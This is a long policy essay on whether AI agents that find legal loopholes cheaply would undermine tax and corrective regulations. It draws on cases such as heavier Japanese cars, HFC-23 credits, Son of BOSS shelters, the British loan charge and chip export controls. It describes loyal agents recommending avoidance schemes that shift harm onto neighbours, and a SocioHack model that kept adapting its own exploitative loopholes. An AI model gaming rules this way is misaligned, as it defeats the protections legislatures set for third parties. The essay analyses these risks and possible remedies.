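Some people pay tax because they think they should. In part of Germany, the Protestant church charged its members a local tax but historically did nothing to enforce it. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016) compared what members paid with what they owed. With no threat of punishment, about a fifth paid at least the full amount. This is strong evidence that a sense of duty exists, but most members still paid too little.

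A sense of duty may deter people less from tax avoidance than from tax evasion. Kirchler, Maciejovsky and Schneider (2003) found that Austrian tax officials, students, lawyers and small business owners tended to see evasion negatively but avoidance positively. An agent that truthfully described a scheme as lawful could therefore overcome some people's reluctance without changing their values.

### Money that people leave unclaimed

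Many people do not claim money that lawmakers want them to have. About one in five Americans who qualify for the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-paid workers, does not claim it. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Bhargava and Manoli studied 35,050 people who had left $26 million unclaimed, or about $740 each, even after the IRS wrote to tell them they might be eligible. That is close to the $800 at stake in the household's decision about a loophole. These people needed no adviser, and claiming honestly carried little legal risk.

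The researchers sent the same people another letter, in several versions. The reminder alone led many people to claim, and a simpler form or a clear statement of the amount they could claim led even more to do so. Attempts to reduce worries about stigma or audits made no difference. Many of these people seem to have overlooked the first letter or found it confusing.

Help with paperwork also matters. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019), in *Take-Up and Targeting*, studied elderly people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6% of those left alone had enrolled, compared with 11% of those given information and 18% of those also offered help with the application. Even when offered this free help, more than four in five people did not enrol.

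Critics of the erosion view can point out that even free advice leaves most people inactive, so a $5 agent would not lead all ten million households to use a loophole. But letters and telephone helplines require people to respond, while an agent can notice the opportunity, gather the documents and complete the form during a task its user has already requested. It would remove much of the inattention and effort that kept people from acting in these studies, for loopholes as well as for benefits.

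### What is known about chatbots and tax

Good figures on how many people use chatbots for tax are hard to find, but tax professionals describe the practice as common enough to worry them. Cutajar (2026) warns in *People Are Using AI to Do Their Taxes* that nobody is checking the work. Farris (2026) describes in *AI is creating a new class of tax liability* how accountants have to correct false ideas about tax law that clients get from AI. Accountants' impressions are weak evidence about the typical user, because accountants hear mainly from people who come to them for help and they compete with chatbots for business.

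Tests have measured how often AI tools get taxes wrong. In March 2024 a *Washington Post* columnist put 16 tax questions to the assistants built into two popular tax programs. TurboTax's assistant gave wrong or unhelpful answers to more than half, and H&R Block's to more than 30%. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock and colleagues gave leading models all the information needed to calculate a set of fairly simple American tax returns. The best model got fewer than a third of them completely right. Today's models are several generations newer and probably make far fewer mistakes. Neither test asked for loopholes or measured how many people want them.

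Free tax advice can spread quickly on social media. From about 2022, posts in the United States encouraged people to claim credits for which they did not qualify, including one for fuel used in farming and other off-road work. By 2025 the IRS had imposed more than 32,000 penalties, worth about $162 million, over such claims. These people were making false claims rather than using a loophole, though many may not have known their claims were false. But the episode suggests that tens of thousands of people will copy a tax trick from a stranger if the advice is free and looks easy to follow.

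As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented large numbers of ordinary taxpayers using AI to exploit a loophole. The prediction of mass use is therefore based on these older cases and on what agents can now do. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence against that prediction, because a tax return does not normally show whether AI helped prepare it, and officials may take years to notice a pattern. Most Americans will file their 2026 returns in spring 2027, the first main filing season in which they can use the current generation of agents.

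## What avoidance does to rules meant to prevent harm to others

Lost tax revenue is largely a transfer. When a household avoids $800 in income tax, it gains most of what the government loses. The taxes that replace this revenue discourage some work and investment, but the money still exists and a legislature can take it back.

Avoiding a corrective rule can leave much less to take back. Suppose that each unit of a factory's pollution does $50 of harm and the government taxes it at $50. Cleaning up costs $30 a unit, and a paper arrangement that takes the pollution outside the tax costs $10:

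| The factory's choice | Cost to the factory | Harm to others | Tax paid | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans up | $30 | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Pollutes and pays the tax | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Uses the arrangement | $10 | $50 | $0 | $60 |

The last column leaves out the tax because the government receives whatever the factory pays. An honest factory cleans up, but as in the earlier smoke example, a purely loyal agent recommends the arrangement, even though it costs society the most. Doubling the tax would not help, because the arrangement would still cost $10.

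Lost revenue is a poor measure of this damage. The honest factory pays no tax because it has cleaned up its pollution, so the arrangement costs the government nothing, but the neighbours lose $50. If cleaning up cost $70, an honest factory would pollute and pay the tax. The arrangement would then cost the government $50 but add only $10 to society's costs. Avoidance therefore does the most damage where the harm was cheap to prevent.

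### Cars that gained weight

Japan sets fuel-economy targets that get easier in steps as cars get heavier. If, for example, cars below 1,500 kg must travel 15 km on a litre of fuel and heavier ones only 13 km, the maker of a 1,450 kg car that travels 14 km can meet the target by improving the engine or by adding 50 kg. Each company has to meet its targets only on average, but every car moved into a heavier class makes that average easier to reach.

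Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the new car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They found more than twice as many models at each weight threshold as at nearby weights. When the government introduced new thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights, a shift that buyers' tastes can hardly explain.

Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule led manufacturers to make 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kg. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. They put the loss at roughly $1 billion a year, based on the extra deaths. The car makers' response therefore worked against the rule's aim of saving fuel and created a second external harm.

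The weight steps did have a legitimate purpose. A single target for all cars would force makers of heavy cars to spend much more on each further improvement than makers of light ones. In the researchers' simulations, weight-based targets did better than a single target, but a single target did better still if companies that beat it could sell their surplus to those that fell short.

### Crossovers that count as trucks

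The United States sets separate fuel-economy targets for passenger cars and light trucks. According to EIA's *Crossover utility vehicles blur distinction between passenger cars and light trucks*, trucks face looser standards and generally use more fuel. A crossover, which looks like an SUV but shares much of its design with a car, can count as a truck if it has four-wheel drive and meets at least four of five criteria for ground clearance and similar measurements. The same model with two-wheel drive may count as a car.

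According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Makes a Car a Truck*, even the PT Cruiser, a compact car, could once qualify as a truck. Regulators then moved small two-wheel-drive SUVs into the car category but left four-wheel-drive crossovers in the truck category. The Department of Energy counted nearly 1.1 million of the reclassified SUVs in model year 2011, or 9.4% of sales.

The effect is harder to measure here than in Japan. Passenger cars fell from about 64% of new vehicles in 2012 to about 37% in 2021. Size-based standards, which took effect in 2012, may have contributed, according to an official analysis described in The New Republic's *Remember That Time the EPA Killed the Sedan?* But many buyers wanted SUVs anyway, and petrol became much cheaper after 2014. Whatever the cause, the shift reduces the fuel that the rule saves. Official estimates of the fleet's average fuel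 economy assume a mix of cars and trucks that does not always come about, according to S&P Global.

The American road safety agency, NHTSA, changed the categories again in September 2026. *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026) says earlier rules pushed manufacturers into designs that neither suited buyers nor consistently saved fuel. By then the categories mattered less. Experts cited in Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* say the new standards carry no penalties, and the Environmental Protection Agency had already repealed its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February (*Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The rules now give manufacturers little reason to make a car count as a truck, but also little reason to save fuel.

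### Fuel savings that appeared only in the laboratory

European rules and taxes began to reward low fuel consumption in laboratory tests from about 2007. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' test results with the fuel that more than 250,000 Dutch drivers used over 12 years. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and the gap was fairly stable. The gap then grew, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models.

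About 65% of the improvement in the ratings since the policy began was therefore false. With carbon dioxide valued at $40 a tonne, the missing savings were worth $1.2 billion a year across Europe. The data do not separate lawful use of lenient test conditions from cheating like Volkswagen's, so creative compliance accounts for only part of this figure.

Reynaert and Sallee also found that buyers gained from gaming on balance, even when they were misled by the ratings. Gaming made the rule cheaper to meet, which kept car prices down by more than the misleading ratings cost buyers. But their measure of buyers' gains leaves out harm to the climate. An agent that served only a car buyer would leave it out too, and could correctly conclude that gaming was good for its user.

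### Waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, let factories in developing countries earn credits for destroying HFC-23 under its Clean Development Mechanism. The factories sold the credits to polluters in richer countries, who could then emit more. Each credit stood for a tonne of carbon dioxide, and destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits.

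Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, explain how the rules invited abuse. For most plants, the yearly limit on credits came from the plant's own record up to 2004:

limit = highest yearly output of refrigerant × lowest share of waste gas (at most 3%).

But the scheme became public in 2003, while plants could still change their record. Suppose a plant raised its output from 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes in 2004, with a waste share of 3%. Its limit would rise from 240 to 300 tonnes of HFC-23, worth another 702,000 credits a year, or about $7 million at $10 a credit. The equipment to destroy the gas cost about $13.6 million to install.

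Lambert Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. One plant sharply cut or even stopped its refrigerant production once it had used up its credits for the year.

Russia took part in a parallel scheme with weaker supervision. SEI's *Joint Implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds* reports that the operators of three chemical plants removed safeguards in 2011 and then generated more waste gas than ever before. At one plant, waste SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas, rose from 2% to 16.9% of useful output. Schneider estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million extra credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*.

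The plants did destroy the extra gas. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that the harm came from the credits, because countries that bought them did not have to cut their own emissions.

The Clean Development Mechanism may nevertheless have done no net damage. Munnings and colleagues studied twelve plants in China and Mexico that received credits for 41,527 tonnes of HFC-23 between 2006 and 2013. In their middle scenario, about 5,900 of those tonnes represented no real reduction. But the plants also destroyed almost exactly the same amount without receiving credits for it, because regulators had based the limits on each plant's lowest waste share and had not raised them as production grew.

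This result depends on how much gas the plants would have released without the scheme, which nobody could observe. Under the researchers' other assumptions, the outcome ranges from a net increase in emissions equal to 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to a net decrease of more than 500 million. Even under the least favourable assumptions, about two-thirds of the credited tonnes were real reductions.

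Companies in the European Union could no longer use these credits after April 2013. Munnings and colleagues warned that if the plants left the scheme, they would release gas equal to about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Abolishing a rule because people game it can therefore bring back more harm than the gaming caused. The researchers suggest paying directly for the equipment, which would cost far less than the credits and give plants no reason to make more waste.

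### Farms just under the limit

Large livestock farms in the United States face stricter pollution rules than small ones, because manure can contaminate rivers and wells. Ito and Sallee cite a study by Sneeringer and Key, who found that farms shrank to stay under a size threshold for the stricter rules. For pigs, the main federal threshold is 2,500 animals weighing at least 55 pounds each. Two 2,400-pig farms together produce about as much manure as one 4,800-pig farm, but neither of the two counts as large.

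Regulators anticipated the simplest version of this trick, so they treat adjoining farms with the same owner as one. To get around that, an agent would have to suggest separate owners or separate sites, much as Bowater used five companies to sell one plot of land.

Not every threshold has this effect. The Clean Air Act also exempts small firms in some polluted areas, but Becker and Henderson found no sign that firms shrank to qualify. Firms instead moved to counties with looser rules.

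### Which rules are easiest to game

These rules all rely on something that is easier to change than the harm itself. The main weak points are:

| What the rule relies on | A cheap way round it | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Stay just under it, or split one activity into several | Count connected activities together, or raise the charge gradually |
| A category | Change the feature that decides the category | Apply the same charge to every category |
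| A figure the firm reports or tests itself | Choose favourable years or test conditions | Have an independent body measure ordinary use |
| A cap on liability | Put the dangerous activity in a company with few assets | Require insurance against the full harm |

Shipping illustrates the problem with liability caps, since shipowners often hold each ship in a separate company. Suppose a tanker has a 1% chance each year of causing a $200 million spill, and safety equipment costing $1 million a year would prevent it. An owner liable for the full harm would expect to lose $2 million a year without the equipment, so would buy it. If the owner is a company whose only asset is a $20 million ship, victims can recover at most $20 million. The expected loss from claims falls to $200,000 a year, which is less than the equipment costs.

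AI agents would lower the cost of some of these methods more than others. Adding 110 kg to a car requires engineering and steel, and a chemical plant has to run its machines to make more waste, but splitting a business or moving assets between companies is mostly paperwork. So the rules most vulnerable to cheap legal advice are probably thresholds and liability caps that apply to each company separately.

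A tax on a directly measured quantity is harder to avoid. A litre of petrol releases almost the same amount of carbon dioxide whether it is burned in a car or a truck, and however well the vehicle did in laboratory tests. A petrol tax therefore applies correctly to all of these vehicles, and drivers can pay less only by burning less. Ito and Sallee regard such a tax as the efficient way to limit greenhouse gases from cars. It would not reduce the danger that heavy cars pose in a crash, which needs a separate rule.

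Exemptions make even a petrol tax easier to game. In the United States, false claims for the farm fuel credit, which relied on such an exemption, spread on social media.

Accurate measurement is also not enough if a rule pays people for reducing something. Inspectors could measure how much HFC-23 a plant destroyed, but not how much it would have released without the scheme. A tax on the gas released would not have required estimating this, and plants would never have profited from making more waste.

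Liability for actual harm is also hard to avoid through wording, because it depends on the damage the defendant caused rather than the category the activity belonged to. But it works only if victims can identify who hurt them, prove it and afford to sue, and if the defendant can pay. These conditions rarely hold when smoke from a hundred factories slightly harms a million people. Agents loyal to the factories' neighbours could gather evidence and combine thousands of small claims that no lawyer would have taken on, though this would not help against a company with no assets.

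Legislatures often have reasons to choose the weaker designs. Voters dislike petrol taxes, and inspecting every small farm may cost more than the damage from the pollution it would prevent. The law could be much harder to game than it is, but it cannot rely on direct measurement everywhere.

### How much leakage a rule can bear

A rule does not have to be watertight to be worth having. Return to the factories, and let *x* be the share that use the paper arrangement while the rest clean up. The average cost to society for each unit is

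$30 × (1 − *x*) + $60 × *x* = $30 + $30*x*.

Without any rule, the cost would be $50, so the rule does some good as long as fewer than two-thirds of factories avoid it. If running the tax costs $5 a unit, that limit falls to one-half. Real rules have different costs, so these limits are only illustrative. By comparison, about 14% of the HFC-23 credits were unearned in the middle scenario, and about 65% of the improvement in European fuel ratings was false.

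Making the arrangement cheaper worsens the outcome, even though each use wastes less money. If an agent cuts the cost to $1, the rule (leaving out the cost of running it) does more good than harm until leakage reaches about 95%. But nearly every factory would use the arrangement at that price, so the cost to society would approach $51 a unit and the neighbours would have almost no protection.

The limit also depends on how the harm builds up. With smoke, half the compliance brings roughly half the benefit, but some harms arrive all at once. Suppose a fish stock collapses if boats catch more than 1,000 tonnes a year, and 95 boats each have a quota of 10 tonnes. If six of them find a lawful way to double their catch, the total reaches 1,010 tonnes. For harms like this, or for an accidental release of a dangerous virus, the law may fail even if almost everyone respects its purpose.

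### Leaky rules compared with an assistant's judgement

A rule with loopholes may still be better than asking assistants to prevent harm on their own. A legislature can commission measurements and hear from the neighbours, whereas an assistant usually hears only from its user, who may sincerely believe the smoke is harmless. If the assistant estimates the harm at $20 when it is really $50, it will see no reason to recommend a $30 clean-up.

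Suppose half the factories avoid the tax, so the average cost to society is $45, ignoring the cost of running the tax. If there were no tax and assistants only warned factory owners about the harm, persuading one in five to clean up, the average would be $46. The tax is slightly better even when half the factories avoid it, and it doesn't depend on how persuasive the assistants are.

But a society can have both the rule and agents that show some restraint. An agent that declines to help avoid the tax does not need to calculate the $50 harm, because the legislature already has. It only has to notice that the arrangement changes the paperwork without reducing the smoke. The trained model in SocioHack recognised 37% of its own loopholes as exploitative. If agents declined that share of the arrangements, and those factories cleaned up instead, the average cost would fall from $45 to about $39.

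An agent can also mistake a real improvement for a trick and refuse it. If it rejects a $10 change of fuel that would remove the pollution, and the factory spends $30 on filters instead, the mistake wastes $20. Correctly refusing a paper arrangement saves society $30, so refusals do more good than harm if more than 40% of them are correct. An agent could meet that standard fairly easily if it refused only arrangements that plainly leave the harm unchanged.

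Some rules are so badly designed that avoiding them helps society. Suppose a regulation requires a factory to install $120 of equipment to prevent $50 of harm. If the factory avoids the rule through a $10 arrangement, the total cost to society is $60, including the harm, instead of $120. More generally, avoidance benefits society only if complying costs more than the harm and the arrangement together.

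A purely loyal agent does not compare the cost of cleaning up with the harm it would prevent. It recommends the arrangement whenever that is the cheapest option for its user, whether cleaning up costs $30 or $120. Any softening of bad rules is therefore accidental, and the agent weakens good rules just as readily. An agent that did make the comparison would be replacing the legislature's estimate of the harm with its own, which is much harder to justify than declining to help with the arrangement. The user could instead ask for an exemption or campaign to change the rule, and an agent could make both cheaper.

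The case for relying on the law to deal with harm to others is strongest where the law charges for a measured quantity or makes people pay for the damage they do. It is much weaker where protection depends on a category or company boundary that an agent can change for a few dollars, and weakest where a small amount of avoidance can cause irreversible harm.

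## Can lawmakers close gaps as fast as agents find them?

A loophole does little damage if lawmakers close it within a week. The number of loopholes open at any time is roughly the number found each year multiplied by the number of years each stays open. If advisers find 100 a year and each stays open for two years, about 200 are open at once. If agents find 1,000 a year, lawmakers have to close each one in about ten weeks to keep the total at 200, unless one change in the law can close several.

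Closing a loophole takes time because officials have to notice it, decide what to do about it, change the law and deal with the people who have already used it. AI could shorten some of these steps much more than others.

### Attack and defence

The LessWrong essay *Can we rely on law* weighs the advantages of governments against those of the people they regulate. Governments can choose which body settles disputes, require a licence for an activity, and make companies report what they are doing. They can spend months testing a law before they publish it, and amend it afterwards. Rich governments can also afford more computing power than almost anyone they regulate.

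The people whom governments regulate adopt new tools faster than a cautious bureaucracy does, and they can read the government's rules while keeping their own plans private. They can search a huge body of law, most of which nobody has checked for gaps, and they may need only one gap that works. The essay concludes that governments can harden rules where the stakes are very high, such as those on advanced AI, but not the whole legal system.

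Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. The essay suggests that the US government could keep the best models for itself, and cites an executive order of June 2026 as a precedent. But that order called for a voluntary framework, under which the government would get access to a model up to 30 days before its release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). A month may be long enough to search one bill for gaps, but not to search all of American tax law for them and pass amendments to close them.

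However, needing only one success is a great advantage to a computer hacker, who can keep a stolen file, but less of an advantage to a taxpayer, because a court or legislature may take back the money saved years later.

### Son of BOSS

In the late 1990s, American law firms, accounting firms and banks began selling a family of tax shelters known as Son of BOSS, which included KPMG's BLIPS. Mondaq (2004) describes a version that used options, contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a client bought one option for $10 million and sold a very similar one for $9.9 million, for a net cost of $100,000. The client put both into a partnership and claimed that their stake in it had cost $10 million, ignoring the obligation from the option they had sold. When the client left the partnership, they claimed a loss of about $9.9 million.

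The IRS reacted fairly quickly. In August 2000 it declared the scheme abusive and ordered promoters to keep lists of investors, according to its *Strong Response to “Son of Boss” Settlement Initiative*. But finding the buyers took years of investigations and court orders. In May 2004 the IRS (2004) reported learning of at least 500 undisclosed transactions in the previous 90 days.

That month the IRS offered a settlement. Buyers had to give up the whole claimed loss, and those who had not already disclosed the scheme also had to pay a penalty of 10% or 20%. Those who refused the settlement faced a 40% penalty. By March 2005, the IRS had collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 of the roughly 1,800 participants (IRS, 2005).

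Some of the others fought for years. In *Home Concrete* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against the government because the IRS had reassessed the tax after the usual three-year limit. In *Woods* (2013), the court held that the 40% penalty could apply to a scheme of this kind. Most buyers therefore lost their gains, but the last major ruling came 13 years after the IRS notice. AI could probably have spotted such large and strange losses on tax returns much sooner, but it would not have settled the fights over client lists or shortened the appeals.

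### Britain's early warning system

Britain tried to shorten the first part of the delay, when officials do not yet know that a scheme exists. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) used to discover most schemes from tax returns, which arrived months after the end of the tax year. In 2004 the government introduced the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime, or DOTAS. The National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012) sets out how it works:

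1. A promoter who designs or sells certain types of scheme must describe each new one to HMRC.
2. HMRC gives the scheme a reference number.
3. The promoter passes the number on to clients, who must put it on their tax returns.
4. HMRC accepts that the scheme works, challenges its users or asks ministers to change the law.

The table combines the audit office's count of disclosures with corrected figures that a minister gave Parliament, published in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Corrections* (2012). The years in the last column run from June to May.

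| Year | Schemes disclosed | Disclosed schemes targeted by a change in the law |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 503 | No figure |
| 2005–06 | 607 | 224 |
| 2006–07 | 346 | 177 |
| 2007–08 | 277 | 104 |
| 2008–09 | 118 to 177 | 40 |
| 2009–10 | 118 to 177 | 15 |
| 2010–11 | 118 to 177 | 9 |

Changes in the law dealt with 569 schemes in these six years. HMRC counted 93 anti-avoidance changes between 2004 and 2012, so each dealt with about six schemes on average. The last column falls faster than the number of disclosures, perhaps because HMRC came to believe most new schemes would fail in court anyway.

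Lawmakers can stop a scheme long before they finish legislating against it. On 5 March 2012, a promoter disclosed a scheme that used a property business to create artificial losses for wealthy people. Eight days later, ministers announced a change in the law to block it, and Parliament then passed the change with effect from the date of the announcement.

Promoters adapted, much as SocioHack's model did when researchers patched its loopholes. After Parliament acted against one type of artificial loss in March 2007, promoters switched to schemes based on relief for interest payments. HMRC identified 82 variants of the partnership loss scheme alone. In 2012 the National Audit Office found no evidence that people were using such schemes less.

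Disclosures did fall sharply after that. Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013) reports 77 in the year to September 2013, and the total fall since 2005–06 is more than 95%, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tax Avoidance*. Part of the fall reflected less use of avoidance schemes. The number of employers using them dropped from 6,000 in 2013–14 to about 1,000 in 2019–20, according to HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2019 to 2020)*.

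But some promoters stopped telling HMRC about their schemes. HMRC's *Disclosure of Disguised Remuneration schemes* shows that disclosures of loan schemes ended after 2013–14. Promoters went on selling them. A promoter could usually escape a penalty by getting a lawyer's opinion that the scheme did not need disclosing, and by late 2012 HMRC had secured only 11 penalties, each of £5,000. HMRC now looks for hidden schemes in payroll data, and since 2021 it has been able to give a number to a scheme that nobody has disclosed. Ross Martin's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK 2020-21* reports that HMRC had numbered 19 such schemes by September 2022.

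AI agents would make it harder to rely on promoters to report schemes, because a household's own agent could work one out without a promoter. Lawmakers could put the reporting duty on the agent's developer, which could report a new scheme without naming the users. But this would not reach people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### The loan charge

The loan schemes that spread among British contractors illustrate the harm of closing a loophole late. In *Dextra* (2002), HMRC failed to establish that income tax was due on money a trust had lent to employees. McCann thinks this defeat and a later one encouraged promoters to expand. The government warned in late 2004 that it might change the law retroactively, and legislated against disguised pay in 2011. Promoters altered their schemes and claimed the new versions complied.

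Parliament finally passed the loan charge in 2017. It added together all the loans that a person still owed on 5 April 2019 and taxed them as income of a single year. Someone who had received £10,000 a year in loans for ten years was taxed as if they had earned an extra £100,000 in one year, and could owe 40% on much of it instead of 20%. The charge also applied where HMRC had missed its normal deadline for claiming the tax. Some promoters then sold new schemes to avoid the loan charge.

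The charge left no doubt that the loans were taxable, but it was a political disaster. The government softened it after a review in 2019 and ordered another review in 2025. In HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025), ministers accepted that it was an "extraordinary piece of legislation". They offered terms that could at least halve most individuals' remaining debts and cancel them entirely for about 30%. People who had already paid in full then accused the government of betrayal, Computer Weekly reports. HMRC plans to contact everyone still affected by the end of the 2027–28 tax year, about 26 years after *Dextra*, according to Ross Martin's *Independent loan charge government response*.

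A government would find it much harder to send retroactive bills to ten million households than to 45,000 users of loan schemes. The households would also have been told by their agents that the scheme was lawful. Changing the law from the date of an announcement, as ministers did in March 2012, causes much less resentment because people can stop in time, but it only works if officials learn of the scheme early.

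### Computer chips designed to fit the rules

American export controls on AI chips are a good test of whether a government can close loopholes in rules it considers vital. Officials regard the controls as a matter of national security and can change them without waiting for Congress.

The first version of the U.S. export controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Within months, Nvidia was offering China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. Officials later said the original controls had left China with chips that could train AI models almost as well as the best chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

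In October 2023, the government stopped relying on connection speed and added a limit on "performance density", or processing power relative to chip size. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials expected this to capture both Nvidia chips. The government also supplemented the rule with a standard. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* describes a "gray zone" for chips that stay below the main limit but defeat its purpose, some of which would require advance notice or a licence. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) described "the rules will catch up" as the message to chip designers.

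They did catch up in some cases, but at very different speeds:

| Gap | Government's response |
|---|---|
| Chips with slower connections (A800 and H800) | Closed in October 2023, about a year after the first rule |
| A chip with less processing power but fast memory (H20) | Exports halted in April 2025, then allowed again three months later |
| Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Clarified in May 2026 |
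| Renting chips in other countries' data centres | New restrictions in November 2026 |

Exports of the H20 chip reflected a political choice as much as a technical gap. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the Trump administration stopped the exports and then assured Nvidia that it could resume them. Officials also disagreed about whether a gap for foreign subsidiaries had ever existed. *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Chinese companies may have been able to buy advanced chips through subsidiaries for 18 months without a licence.

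Renting was known before 2026, since CSIS had mentioned it in its account of the 2023 update. The new rule aims to stop companies from getting round the controls "through remote computing arrangements", according to the export bureau, quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

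This record gives only limited support to the hope that governments can make their most important rules harder to get around. Nvidia had to redesign a physical product, whereas an agent could rearrange a set of contracts in days. However, the early controls allowed anything below a threshold, so they did not test the essay's strongest suggestion, a ban on everything without a licence. The newer rules move in that direction, but they also make buying harder for honest customers.

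### What AI offers lawmakers

Officials already search draft laws for gaps. In 2012 HMRC had an anti-avoidance group of 85 people whose tasks included trying to make new legislation "avoidance proof". AI could search far more widely by reading a bill together with all the existing law and looking for combinations of provisions that reduce someone's tax. Experts would check the most promising schemes, drafters would amend the bill, and the AI would search again.

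Blair-Stanek and colleagues, who tested models on 36 tax schemes, had this use in mind. They gave the full set to researchers at the IRS but published only five, partly to avoid helping people who want to design shelters. A tool that finds gaps for policymakers can also find them for taxpayers. Fratrič and colleagues present their search program as an assistant for policymakers, but they also ask whether AI could make tax planning broadly available.

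Even a fairly thorough search may not be enough. Suppose that officials find 90 of the 100 gaps in a bill, and that 1,000 agents then search for the rest. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of finding a particular gap, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup>,

which is more than 99.99%. But the searches will not be independent if everyone uses the same model, because a gap that the officials' copy missed will probably be hard for the other copies to find as well. This protection lasts until a better model appears. Officials would therefore have to repeat the search with each new model, and even 30 days of early access would be valuable for that.

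AI could also search tax returns for schemes, and could detect within days that many households had made the same unusual entries.

The LessWrong essay also suggests that models could predict how judges would apply a broad standard, which would make standards less uncertain for honest people. But a purely loyal agent could use the same predictions to find out exactly how far its user can go.

There is little evidence yet of how well any of this works in government. The IRS said in 2023 that it was using AI to choose large partnerships to audit. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to use AI to draft and review laws, and expected it to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. But as of December 2026, no tax authority or legislature appears to have published results from using AI to find loopholes in a bill before it passed.

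### Delays that AI does not remove

Legislatures have limited time to debate amendments, even if an AI can draft one in an hour. HMRC's 93 changes in eight years average about 12 a year. Legislatures can delegate the work to an agency. The Commerce Department, for example, relied on a 2018 statute to issue its November 2026 chip rule without prior consultation. But courts may insist on slower procedures, as the US Treasury found with its regulation against schemes like Liberty Global's.

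Courts have even less spare capacity. In August 2012 HMRC had 41,000 open avoidance cases involving individuals and smaller companies. Courts and tribunals had decided 60 avoidance cases since April 2010, about 24 a year. At that rate, hearing every case separately would take around 1,700 years. HMRC therefore took a few lead cases to court and tried, not always successfully, to apply the results to everyone else. This approach would stop working if agents produced thousands of different schemes.

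People also need time to learn what the law is. Lon Fuller listed constant change among the ways a legal system can fail, because people cannot plan around rules that keep changing. A household with a good agent might cope with tax rules that changed every week, but one without an agent would be unable to keep up. Even the household with an agent could suffer if it had bought a home or started a business because of a rule that lawmakers then repealed.

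Finally, many gaps stay open because someone profits from them. American fund managers pay tax at capital gains rates on much of what they earn by investing other people's money. The top rate is 20%, compared with 37% for a salary. Members of Congress have tried to change this since 2007, and an attempt in 2022 failed when one senator, Kyrsten Sinema, refused to support it. A better tool for finding loopholes would make no difference here, because everyone involved already knows about this one. A loophole that millions of voters use could become just as hard to close, which is another reason for lawmakers to act early.
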